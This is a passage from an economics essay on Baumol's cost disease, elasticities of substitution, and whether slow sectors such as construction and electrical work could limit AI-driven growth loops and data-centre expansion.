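People in Baumol's economy become richer even as growth slows. In the example, a worker's wage at first buys half a unit of each good. After the tenfold improvement, the slow good still costs one worker's wage but the fast good costs a tenth of that, so the relative price of the slow good has risen tenfold. The wage now buys 0.91 units of each, which is 82 percent more of the slow good than before. Expensive childcare therefore doesn't mean that a society can afford less of it, provided that wages rise with productivity, as Baumol assumed.

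Coey (2025) argues that measured growth could fall to zero even in a society that AI had made enormously richer. If AI made software almost free, software would become such a small part of spending that further improvements would add little to measured GDP. But in the example with equal quantities, living standards rise only as much as output does, and both stop rising once they have doubled. People can become many times richer only if the slow sector starts as a small part of spending, consumers are willing to switch to the goods that become cheaper, or the statistics miss much of the benefit, as they did when lighting became cheap.

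Some of AI's output may already be losing value in this way. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analyzed about 490,000 company earnings calls, and one of them, Serdar Ozkan, expects that whatever AI makes abundant will probably also become less valuable (Fortune, 2026). Falling prices do erase the gains from a firm's revenue. Fortune concludes that they erase them from the productivity data too, but a correct price index would count cheaper marketing copy as more real output, so the gain would stay in the data. Later improvements in marketing copy would count for less.

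Inventors can also find substitutes for the slow good. A recording of the horn quintet takes as long to play as a concert, but millions of people can listen to it. Baumol noted in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. Coey adds that the incentive to invent such substitutes grows as the slow good becomes more expensive. The substitutes do not have to be perfect, since most listening no longer requires a live performance even though some people still pay to attend one.

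Slow sectors can also speed up. Baumol argued that productivity in retailing, by its nature, could not keep rising, despite supermarkets and self-service. But in the data used by Duernecker and colleagues, labour productivity in retailing grew by 2.1 percent a year after the war, well above the 1.2 percent average for services. Even in the category that includes the performing arts, spectator sports and museums, productivity grew slightly faster than average.

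A sector's past productivity growth is an unreliable guide to its future growth. Of 37 service industries, four moved from below-average to above-average productivity growth between 1947–1983 and 1983–2019, and 11 moved the other way. The 22 that did not change were mostly larger and accounted for about 79 percent of the value added in services.

### Expensive services and scarce inputs

Both goods in Baumol's model are final goods, which people buy for their own use. Neither sector needs the other's output to produce its own. An input that other producers need can cause a different problem, although the arithmetic may look the same.

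Suppose the fast good is robots and the slow one is haircuts, and each worker can make ten robots or give one haircut. If nobody cut hair, 100 workers could make 1,000 robots. They make only 91 because people want one haircut for every robot. If investors outbid the people who want haircuts, hairdressers will move to the robot factory and robot production will rise.

Suppose nobody wants haircuts, but the law requires a person to inspect every robot before it leaves the factory. At first, assembling a robot takes one day of work and inspecting it takes another, so 100 workers finish 50 robots a day. When assembly becomes ten times faster, they finish 91, and even with fully automatic assembly they could finish only 100. These are the same numbers as before, but investors can no longer raise output by spending more on robots. To raise it further, they need faster inspections, a machine that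 can do them, or a change in the law.

Slow inspections would therefore limit how fast robots could build more robots, but expensive haircuts would not. Both services become more expensive as assembly improves, so one cannot tell from a rising price whether a service is slowing robot production or is merely expensive.

Estimates of Baumol's drag do not answer this question either, because they take productivity growth in each industry as given and measure only what happens when spending shifts between industries. If slow progress in batteries had held back electric cars, the calculation would record slow productivity growth in car making and attribute none of it to batteries. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites early evidence from Acemoglu and colleagues suggesting that a lack of innovation in some sectors holds back others that depend on them, and may have contributed to the productivity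 slowdown in rich countries. A historical drag of a quarter or half a point a year is therefore not an upper limit on how much a scarce input could slow growth.

Links between industries can also spread gains. An earlier analysis of AI, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), counted cheaper inputs as a benefit on top of the direct gains in each sector. If AI makes engineering design cheaper, every manufacturer that buys designs saves money, even if it doesn't use AI itself.

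Many industries sell both final services and inputs. A lawyer provides a final service when handling a divorce and an input when helping a client get a permit for a power station. Construction supplies homes to families and factories to firms. An industry's total share of spending is therefore a poor measure of how much robot or chip production depends on it.

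## Essential tasks: how much one unautomated sector limits output

In Baumol's model, a slow sector severely limits growth when σ is 0 and does not slow it when σ is 1. Between those values, small differences in σ greatly change how much the sector slows growth.

### What σ measures

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs they use when the relative price changes by 1 percent. If electricians become 10 percent more expensive relative to robots and σ is 0.3, firms use only about 3 percent fewer electricians per robot, so the share of spending that goes to electricians rises. If σ is 1, the fall in use cancels out the rise in price and the shares stay the same. If σ is above 1, firms switch to robots enough that the electricians' share shrinks.

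Economists build this into a constant-elasticity production function, which combines the outputs of separate tasks into total output. With one group of slow tasks and one group of fast ones, it is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a S^((σ−1)/σ) + b F^((σ−1)/σ)

where Y is total output, S and F are the outputs of the slow and fast tasks, and a and b are their weights. The formula is easiest to read at σ = 0.5, where every exponent equals −1:

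1/Y = a/S + b/F

If both weights are one half and both outputs start at 1, Y also starts at 1. If the fast tasks then improve tenfold, b/F falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and total output rises to 1.8. If they improve without limit, b/F approaches zero and total output approaches 2. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling is lower, at 1.35.

At σ = 1, output has no ceiling, and a tenfold improvement in the fast tasks multiplies it by 3.2. At σ = 2, the same improvement multiplies output by 4.3, and the economy could keep growing even if the slow tasks stopped. A slow task becomes a weak link only when σ is below 1. Jones compares weak links to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, since no improvement to the rest of the shuttle could have made up for it.

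### The gain from unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti use the function to ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. In a competitive economy, each term on the right-hand side is proportional to what buyers spend on those tasks. If the improved tasks have a share s of spending, their term vanishes and a fraction 1 − s remains. At σ = 0.5, this means that 1/Y falls to 1 − s of its old value, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For any σ below 1, the rise is

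new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. At σ = 0.3, the exponent is 0.43, and unlimited software would raise output by only 0.9 percent. In talks, Jones says that unlimited software would make people "just 2% richer". That is the result at σ = 0.5, where the gain roughly equals software's share of GDP.

Cognitive work is a much larger part of the economy. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive tasks. If machines could do that third of the economy's work without limit, they report that output would rise by 18 percent at σ = 0.3. It would rise by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and more than triple at σ = 0.75.

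These gains are small partly because the calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, so even unlimited software cannot drive a truck or design a better robot. They also assume that the programmers it replaces do no other work. Jones and Tonetti present the calculations as warm-up exercises, and their growth simulations let automation spread to more tasks.

### When only one sector is left

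The same formula applies to the opposite case, in which machines become infinitely productive in every sector but one. Suppose that sector accounts for 4 percent of spending, about the size of US construction, and its output stays fixed. Then s is 0.96 and 1/(1 − s) is 25. The table shows how much total output rises if everything else improves tenfold, a hundredfold or without limit.

| σ | Everything else improves 10-fold | 100-fold | Without limit |
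|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8-fold | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 7.4-fold | 20-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.75 | 8.7-fold | 67-fold | 15,625-fold |

At σ = 0.3, one small sector limits the economy to four times its present size, and a tenfold improvement elsewhere is almost enough to reach that limit. At σ = 0.75, the sector hardly matters until the rest of the economy has improved more than a hundredfold. Reaching the 15,625-fold limit at this σ would take improvements of many billionfold. Something else would limit growth long before then, so the figure is not a forecast.

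At low σ, most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent of the economy. At σ = 0.3, making output unlimited in half of the economy raises total output by 35 percent, and doing so in 90 percent raises it to 2.7 times its original level. Going from 96 to 99 percent raises it from 4 to 7 times the original level, which adds more than the first 90 percent did. This is why Jones expects large gains only after people have automated the vast majority of weak links.

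### Where the freed workers could go

The fourfold limit depends on the remaining sector never producing more than it does today. But if machines do everything else, the workers they replace can move to the sector that still needs people. Binder argues that this makes a few unautomated tasks much less of an obstacle than they seem. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder expects that engineers will probably have automated that task too by then.

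Binder's figure would hold even with no substitution (σ = 0), when each unit of output needs as much human work as before.

In the example with one remaining sector, total output rises in proportion to that sector's output once everything else is unlimited. Suppose labour is the only input in the economy, the sector starts with 4 percent of the workers, and everyone else moves into it. Its output then rises 25-fold. Multiplying this by the fourfold gain at σ = 0.3 gives a rise of about 100-fold. In symbols, the gain becomes

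(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti use an expression of the same form to show how automation raises productivity by concentrating workers on fewer tasks, so the economists' mathematics allows for Binder's point. The difference between a 4-fold and a 100-fold rise comes entirely from whether workers can move.

The 100-fold figure is too high even if all workers can move into the sector, because labour is not the only cost in today's economy. Labour has received about 65 percent of income in US private business. A sector that receives 4 percent of spending and pays it all out in wages at the average rate would therefore already employ about 6 percent of workers. If all other workers joined it, it could grow about 16-fold, which would raise total output about 65-fold.

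New workers would also be less productive at first, as inexperienced crews have been in past construction booms. Training would reduce this loss but take up experienced workers' time. A profession that expanded its trained workforce by 20 percent a year would take almost 18 years to grow 25-fold, while one that doubled every year would take less than five. General building labour is probably closer to the faster case and surgery to the slower one.

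Some people could never do the work. Many accountants in their late fifties could not carry plasterboard all day, and not every builder could calm a confused patient at night. AI could guide beginners through each step, and lifting equipment could reduce the need for strength. But if machines supplied enough guidance and strength, the sector would already be partly automated.

Equipment should limit the sector only for a while, because machines that can make everything else in unlimited quantities can also make cranes and drills. But Binder expects that investors will at first outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and that there will be a shortage of the machine tools needed to build more machines. Factories might even hire more people during the boom, leaving fewer for other work.

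Land is a more lasting constraint because nobody can make more of it in the places where people want to live. Suppose land accounts for a fifth of the remaining sector's costs, and the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is 0.5. If the workforce grew 25-fold on the same land, the sector's output would rise only 4.3-fold. Even with unlimited workers, it could rise no more than fivefold.

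The table applies these limits one at a time at σ = 0.3. In every row except the second, the sector starts with 4 percent of the workers. The shares are illustrations rather than estimates.

| What happens to the remaining sector | Its output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| No new workers join | Unchanged | 4-fold |
| All join, but the sector already employs 6 percent of workers | 16-fold | 65-fold |
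| All join, but newcomers do half as much work | 13-fold | 52-fold |
| Only a third of the freed workers can join | 9-fold | 36-fold |
| All join, but the land is fixed | 4.3-fold | 17-fold |
| All join and work as well as existing staff | 25-fold | 99-fold |

All these results except the first allow far more growth than the fixed-sector calculation. A shortage of people is therefore a weak reason to expect one small sector to stop growth, as long as people have time to retrain. This argument fails if something other than labour limits the sector. For example, if a city approves only 1,000 homes a year, doubling the number of builders will not raise construction above that limit.

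Freed workers raise output less when much of the economy remains unautomated, because they add proportionally less to the workforce there. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, by Matthew Barnett, estimates that people could do about 34 percent of US job tasks remotely. Barnett supposes that AI takes over all of these tasks and that half of the displaced workers move to tasks that must be done in person. At σ = 0.5, output would almost double. If nobody moved, the formula would give a rise of about 50 percent.

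### Estimates of σ

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 but have no direct measurement of it. They rely on studies of how readily firms substitute machinery and other capital for labour. When wages rise, firms use more capital on tasks already automated and also automate more tasks. The studies capture both responses, but σ in the model describes only substitution between tasks while the set of automated tasks stays fixed. On this reasoning, their estimates are upper limits on σ.

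*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which would make weak links fairly unimportant. But researchers tend to discard estimates below zero because they make no economic sense, while equally mistaken high estimates look plausible and get published. Correcting for this bias reduced the average to 0.5. It fell to 0.3 when Gechert and colleagues also favored studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use information on how firms respond to the cost of capital.

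The preferred estimate of σ has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.6. If the remaining sector's output is fixed, this range implies anything from no gain in total output to a 125-fold gain. The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject σ = 1 for capital and labour, but too imprecise to forecast the size of an automated economy.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated a higher elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole. They started from individual factories and combined substitution within each factory with shifts in production between factories that use different amounts of machinery.

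An elasticity between capital and labour may be the wrong guide to how well other goods could replace a particular sector's output. Nordhaus's data on US industries imply a higher elasticity between goods. Dividing the extra growth in an industry's output by the fall in its relative price gives about 0.8, though changes in income and taste may also have affected what people bought.

Producers can't swap inputs as easily as consumers can swap products. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a critique of Barnett's estimates, cites a well-known model by the economists Baqaee and Farhi. The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from, but only 0.001 between the inputs that industries buy from one another. A family can spend less on restaurants and more on clothes, but a car maker can't use extra tyres instead of a windscreen. According to the critique,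 these elasticities are hard to identify from data.

Barnett argues for a much higher σ between remote and in-person work. About a third of US workers switched to working remotely in 2020, yet GDP fell only 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the production function to data from this period gives σ of about 13, though Barnett advises against taking the exact number seriously. Estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled workers mostly lie between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias could raise them to about 4.

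The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ. As the critique points out, the work that moved online was the work people could most easily do from home, and government spending supported the economy in the meantime. The fact that accountants can work from home does not show that their work can substitute for a bricklayer's. The figures for skilled and unskilled workers have a similar problem, because graduates can do manual work such as bricklaying, which software cannot do.

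| What substitutes for what | Elasticity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that industries buy from one another | Close to 0 | *Comment on Barnett (2025)* |
| Capital and labour, many countries | 0.3 (0 to 0.6) | Gechert and colleagues |
| Capital and labour, US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | Oberfield and Raval |
| Output of different US industries | About 0.8 | Calculated from Nordhaus |
| Skilled and unskilled workers | 1 to 3, possibly 4 | Epoch AI |

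No single σ therefore fits every slow sector. A sector that sells mainly to families probably limits total output much less than the calculations at σ = 0.3 imply. If a sector instead supplies a part or service that factories cannot do without, it may limit output more, and growth then depends almost entirely on whether that sector can expand.

### The falling income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti also find support for a low σ in the history of computing. The share of US private business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computers became far more powerful and widespread over those decades, but their price fell so quickly that their share of income still declined, as an elasticity below 1 predicts.

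The fall supports a σ below 1, but not one as low as 0.3. Suppose the price of computing fell 100-fold relative to other prices after 2000, a modest assumption given its earlier decline. If σ were 0.3 and computers did the same tasks throughout, their share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to less than 0.2 percent. Under the same assumptions, a drop to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.9.

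Computers took over new tasks during this period, including photography, maps and much of retailing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new task raises the share, counteracting the effect of falling prices. A σ of 0.3 could therefore be correct if computers took on enough new work. But in that case, the same history also shows how quickly a cheap technology can spread to new tasks, and the one-off calculations exclude that spread.

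### Whether past values of σ will hold

Economists estimate σ from fairly small price changes. In the example with one fixed sector and σ = 0.3, the price of that sector's output would rise about 100-fold relative to goods in general. Nobody has observed how an economy responds to a change of that size.

Substitution could become harder as remote work gets cheaper. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* illustrates this with an economy of accountants and bricklayers. Each firm needs remote and on-site work in almost fixed proportions, but customers switch easily between the two kinds of firm. When remote work becomes cheap, customers buy more accounting, so the economy appears very flexible. But accounting firms also need some on-site workers, and these become scarce once most customers have switched. In one version, σ starts above 10, but output never exceeds 2.3 times its initial level.

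Substitution could also become easier as people have more time to adjust. Gechert and colleagues found that short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones, because a firm cannot rebuild its factory in the year that wages rise. But there is little sign that economies have become much more flexible over generations. The estimates rise by about 0.004 a year, and at that rate they would take about 175 years to reach 1. In US manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval found a slight decline since 1970.

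These trends are weak evidence of what inventors would do if one sector's prices rose 100-fold. A building owner who could not find an electrician to thread cables through old walls might let a robot run them along the surface. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, this counts as a new procedure for the same task, like tilling soil with an ox or a satellite-guided tractor instead of by hand. New procedures can therefore remove a weak link even if σ never changes.

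Coey criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for spreading innovation across all tasks, even though firms would have strong reasons to direct it at the scarcest ones. Coey adds that better machines may make people more productive at tasks they still do themselves. An electrician with a robot that finds hidden cables could rewire more houses while still making the connections by hand.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models part of this response. In the model, machines learn from data, and some tasks have much less data than others. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more capital into the ones with little data, which machines do worst, and the economy eventually becomes fully automated. A low σ therefore does not have to preserve human work forever. But the result describes the very long run, and full automation could come too late to prevent decades of slow growth.

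McCluskey argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) that σ will stop mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and expects weak links after 2030 to be mostly things like energy. But σ would still matter, because a factory without electricity is as idle as one without workers. The important difference is that robots can build more power stations, whereas an economy that depends on human electricians has to wait for people to train.

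## Which slow sectors the feedback loops depend on

Expensive haircuts would not stop anyone from making chips or training AI models, but slow construction could delay both, because nearly every factory, laboratory, power plant and data centre needs a building. Whether it would hold back takeoff, as premise 4 claims, depends on how often each feedback loop needs a new building and how long it can run in existing ones.

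### Four loops

In the software loop, AI systems do the work of AI researchers and find better algorithms. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which find further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this loop on the assumption that the stock of chips never grows, so nobody has to build anything. It estimates that the software behind language models was already doubling in efficiency about every six months. At that rate, the same data centre can do four times as much work after a year.

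The main obstacles to this loop are inside the data centre. A fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought thinks better algorithms could ease both problems by reducing the compute that experiments and training need. More chips would also allow more experiments at once, but *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes limits that extra chips would not remove. Some computations cannot start until earlier ones finish, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work. If coordination improves too slowly, automating research could make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

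In the chip-design loop, AI systems take over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Better chips provide more computing for the same money, which allows more and better AI. The design work happens on computers, but plants still have to make the chips. If existing plants can make a new design, buyers can put the new chips in the racks that held the old ones. A new manufacturing process may need a new or rebuilt plant, and construction then delays the loop.

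The production loop makes more chips instead of better ones. AI companies spend their income on chips and data centres, and people or robots build the plants and power supplies these need. The extra computing power runs more AI, which earns more income and can also control more robots. Each expansion needs construction unless a company can convert an existing building.

The fourth loop covers the whole economy. Households and firms save part of what they produce and invest it in buildings, machines and research, which raise output and so allow more saving. Construction is part of this loop from the start, because a large part of the investment goes into buildings.

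Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the odds that each of the three AI loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The last column of the table shows these odds.

| Loop | What it needs from construction | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nothing, as long as existing chips are enough | about 50% |
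| Chip design | New or rebuilt plants, but only for some new designs | about 65% |
| Chip production | Chip plants, data centres and power supplies | about 80% |
| Whole economy | Buildings for almost every kind of production | no estimate |

These odds are judgements from what Forethought calls a rough research note. They rest on estimates of whether doubling the effort put into a technology more than doubles the result, which is the condition for acceleration in simple growth models. For software, each doubling of effort doubles the result about 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the odds are close to even. For chip design, the figure is perhaps four. Production gets the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a slight improvement in their design would be enough for acceleration.

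The production loop has the best chance of accelerating even though it involves the most construction, but the 80 percent estimate assumes robots that can do all the work of building chip factories, and it leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. Someone who expects construction to resist automation can accept the estimate, reject the assumption behind it, and still forecast a slow takeoff. The odds also don't measure speed, so the production loop could be more likely than the software loop to accelerate and still take much longer to get going.

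### Two kinds of supplier

A bakery buys flour every week and an oven every fifteen years. Economists call the flour an intermediate input, because the bakery uses it up, and the oven an investment good. The US statistical agency counts a good as investment if it is used for more than about a year. The input-output network shows which industries supply one another with intermediate inputs, and the investment network shows which industries supply the buildings, machines and software that other industries use for years.

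*Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth* (Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn, 2023) calculates each industry's average share of the supply of intermediate inputs and of new capital between 1947 and 2019. Construction was a minor supplier of intermediate inputs but the largest supplier of new capital.

| US industry | Share of intermediate inputs | Share of investment goods |
|---|---|---|
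| Construction | 1.9% | 37.0% |
| Professional and technical services | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Machinery | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Computers and electronics | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Other private services, including hairdressing | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Restaurants and other food services | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Hairdressers and builders therefore look about equally unimportant if you look only at the input-output network. The investment network depends on far fewer suppliers. *The Investment Network, Sectoral Comovement, and the Changing U.S. Business Cycle* (vom Lehn and Winberry) finds that a few "investment hubs" produce most investment goods.

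*How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* (Ho, Lashkari and Sarte, 2026) measures what this difference means for growth by comparing construction with food and accommodation, a sector of about the same size. In the paper's model, a 1 percent productivity gain raises GDP in the same year by 0.13 percent if it is in construction and by 0.10 percent if it is in food and accommodation. About 90 percent of the benefit from the gain in food and accommodation reaches consumers immediately, whereas 93 percent of the benefit from the gain in construction arrives in later years, because the economy has more buildings to work with.

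US data from 1947 to 2024 show a similar pattern. Gains in construction productivity had a larger effect on GDP growth one and two years later than in the year they occurred, while gains in food and accommodation had no detectable effect after the first year. This test assumes that changes in productivity are unrelated to other causes of growth. That is a strong assumption for construction, since an interest rate cut could keep builders busier and also raise growth the following year.

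Much of construction's influence also comes through real estate, which is largely housing and which the AI loops hardly use. Real estate buys 77 percent of its investment goods from construction. When Ho and colleagues reduced real estate's reliance on capital to construction's level, the effect of a construction shock on GDP fell by about half. National figures therefore probably overstate how much the AI loops depend on builders, although real estate also includes offices and warehouses that firms rent.

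### Construction and the slowdown in US growth

An industry that makes investment goods affects growth by more than its size suggests. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*, show why with an economy of two sectors, one making consumer goods and the other investment goods. If the investment sector's productivity grows one percentage point a year faster, long-run GDP growth rises by

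s + α / (1 − α)

points, where s is the sector's share of GDP and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Suppose s is 0.2 and α is one third. GDP growth then rises by 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 points. The same improvement in the consumer sector, which is four times as large, raises it by 0.8 points.

The extra half point comes from the economy-wide loop. Cheaper machines let every industry own more of them, and this adds a third of a point to growth. The industry that makes machines also owns more of them, so it can make even more. This adds another ninth of a point, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, with the total approaching one half.

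Foerster and colleagues used 16 sectors and both networks for the real US economy. Construction accounts for 5 percent of value added but has a multiplier of 0.17, so if its productivity growth falls by one percentage point, long-run GDP growth falls by 0.17 points. Services such as hairdressing and repairs account for 3 percent of value added and have a multiplier of only 0.04.

Trend growth in construction's total factor productivity was around 5 percent a year in the 1950s and fell by almost 5 points by 1980. Multiplying that fall by 0.17 gives a loss of about 0.85 points of GDP growth. The full calculation, which also includes changes in the workforce, gives roughly 1 point. Trend GDP growth fell by nearly 3 points between 1950 and 2018, so this small sector accounts for about a third of the decline. Construction contributed almost nothing further after 1980. Manufacturers of durable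 goods, such as cars and computers, caused most of the later fall, taking almost 2 points off trend growth after 2000.

This is the best evidence that slow construction has held back a growth loop. It also suggests that the damage was limited, since the US private economy still grew by about 3.4 percent a year from 1984 to 2000, when construction productivity was stagnant. The estimate for the earlier decades also depends on the construction deflator. If the deflator counted improvements in buildings as price increases after 1970, construction productivity fell less than the figures show, and some of the builders' gains appear in their customers' productivity.

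In the same model, adding construction workers raises growth much as better productivity does. Ho and colleagues put capital's share of income in construction at 14 percent and labour's at 86 percent. If robots made construction's effective workforce grow 10 percentage points a year faster, long-run GDP growth would rise by 10 × 0.86 × 0.17, or about 1.5 points, even if no builder or robot ever became more productive. So in this model, stagnant productivity does not by itself make a sector an obstacle.

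However, the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 throughout, so no single sector can cap output. Its multipliers describe modest changes from the present economy. *Interdependent Total Factor Productivity in an Input-Output model* (Bombarde and Krause, 2023) repeats a well-known objection to this kind of calculation. The standard formula implies that losing Walmart would do as much harm as losing all US electricity providers, because the two have similar sales relative to GDP. A multiplier of 0.17 is similarly a poor guide to what would happen if chip output rose a hundredfold while the number of buildings stayed the same.

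Investors may also be able to switch away from slow suppliers. Gaggl and colleagues found that firms treat goods and services as substitutes when they invest, so spending shifts towards whatever is improving fastest, such as software. They attribute more than 20 percent of US growth since 2000 to such shifts within production. For intermediate inputs, however, spending moved towards the slowest suppliers because buyers could not replace them.

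This finding is weaker evidence for fast growth than it seems, because the goods category includes both construction and computer hardware. The estimate therefore does not show whether more chips can make up for fewer buildings. A retailer can replace shops with a website, but the website still runs on a computer in a building. The switch is worthwhile because of how many shops each square metre of data centre can replace.

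### Suppliers that stop innovating

A supplier that improves slowly can also hold back innovation by its customers. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) argues that an industry can often use a new idea only if its suppliers have improved too. On this view, rapid progress in a few industries produces disappointing growth when the others fall behind.

Acemoglu and two colleagues found that an industry's productivity grows more slowly when progress among its suppliers is more uneven, and that progress across US industries has become more uneven. They estimate that US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if progress had stayed as even as it was in 1977–1987. A published *Comment on “Bottlenecks”* objects that their argument does not explain the main turning points in postwar productivity growth: the slowdown of the early 1970s, the recovery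 of the mid-1990s and the second slowdown a decade later. It attributes this failure to the productivity dataset.

Bombarde and Krause turned the idea into a theoretical model in which each industry learns from its suppliers in proportion to how much it buys from them. In this model, one slow industry slows the whole system, though they do not estimate by how much.

This work tracks intermediate inputs, of which construction supplies less than 2 percent, so none of it singles out construction. Slow progress in construction would matter mainly by making new plants expensive, an effect that works through the investment network. But the researchers predict "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity" if the lagging industries ever catch up, according to Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. If AI improved construction and electrical work the way computers improved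 electronics, many ideas that had built up during the years of uneven progress would have the better suppliers they needed.

### The data-centre boom

Data centres are a good test of whether construction limits the production loop, because their owners need new buildings quickly and can pay more than most customers. So far, the loop has kept growing. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Buyers would not have kept ordering at that pace if they had nowhere to put the chips.

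Individual AI data centres have also grown. In September 2026 the largest in operation was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Work on it began only in 2025.

Developers achieved such speeds partly by avoiding ordinary construction. The AI company xAI says it opened the first Colossus in 2024 after 122 days of work. It moved into a disused appliance factory in Memphis and ran mobile gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. Factory-made power and cooling units also reduce the work on site.

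The chip-design loop also reduces the need for construction, because better chips do more computing per watt. If computing per watt improves by 40 percent a year, computing capacity can grow 2.5-fold a year while demand for power grows only 1.8-fold. Demand for floor space probably grows no faster than demand for power.

Even so, some companies have run short of finished sites. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", buildings with power already connected. Slow construction is only one cause of such shortages.

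Electricians are the clearest case of a shortage in construction itself. Higher pay can bring them to a data centre from other sites within weeks, but increasing their total number is slow because a US apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Robots that could wire new buildings would ease the shortage.

Grid connections depend more on procedure and the network's spare capacity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 had applied for its connection almost five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects completed in 2008. Much of that time goes to studies, agreements and network upgrades, so faster construction would save only part of it.

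A data centre can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating its own electricity, but by 2025 the few companies that make large gas turbines had orders stretching years ahead. This shortage of manufacturing capacity shows that a sector with a good productivity record can become a weak link when demand rises faster than its factories can expand.

China has plenty of energy and builds factories quickly, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Faster construction would do little for Huawei while it cannot get enough chips to fill its buildings.

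Chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and growth has slowed a lot since then. Construction may be partly responsible, but we can't tell from the sales figures, because they count chips when they are sold rather than when they are switched on, and because very high growth is easier to achieve from a small base.

Data centre developers have generally been able to speed up construction by paying more and getting priority, because data centres are still a small part of the construction industry. Suppose they employ 2 percent of construction workers and their need for labour doubles every year. After five years they would need 64 percent of the workforce, and after six years more workers than the whole industry has. Long before that, they would be competing for crews with the power stations and chip plants they depend on. Developers can outbid other customers for a few doublings, but after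 that the industry has to expand by training people, building robots or finding methods that need less labour.

Long building times also matter more as growth speeds up. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and a site takes two years to build, developers have to start sites today for 6.25 times the present capacity. If capacity grew tenfold a year, they would have to start sites for 100 times as much. The boom shows that investors will commit money on the first scale, but it gives little evidence of whether they would on the second.

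### What existing buildings allow

The software loop can start without any construction. If software kept doubling in efficiency every six months, the chips in today's data centres could do about 1,000 times as much work after five years. Diminishing returns or a shortage of experiments might end the loop sooner, while automated research might speed it up.

The chip-design loop can also start in existing buildings. If computing per watt improved by 40 percent a year, a data centre that replaced all its chips after five years would get about 5.4 times as much computing from the same electricity. The loop needs builders once designers run out of improvements that existing chip plants can manufacture, or once demand exceeds those plants' output.

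Both loops could therefore cause a fast takeoff in AI capability even if construction never improved, though they could not do the same for physical output. Better software can design a power station or find a cheaper way to make steel, but someone must build or refit a plant before the economy has more electricity or steel.

The production and economy-wide loops can begin with converted buildings, such as xAI's in Memphis or car plants that switch to making robots, but the number of factories to convert is limited. If the first robots can do construction work, they can help build the next plants, and the supply of human builders will matter less with each round. Otherwise, both loops will soon grow only as fast as people can build.

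## What growth models predict when some tasks resist automation

If physical production has to wait for human builders, the long-run effect on growth depends on whether machines can eventually do their work. Even a few tasks that machines can never do would limit growth permanently. If those tasks are automated late, a boom would only be delayed.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies Baumol's cost disease to AI, treating AI as the latest stage in a long process of automating one task after another. This approach can explain why growth stayed steady through a century of automation and why workers' share of income did not fall towards zero. Automating a new task raises the share of income that goes to machines, but the falling price of what machines already do lowers it. The paper concludes that growth may depend less on what an economy does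 well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### Incomplete and full automation

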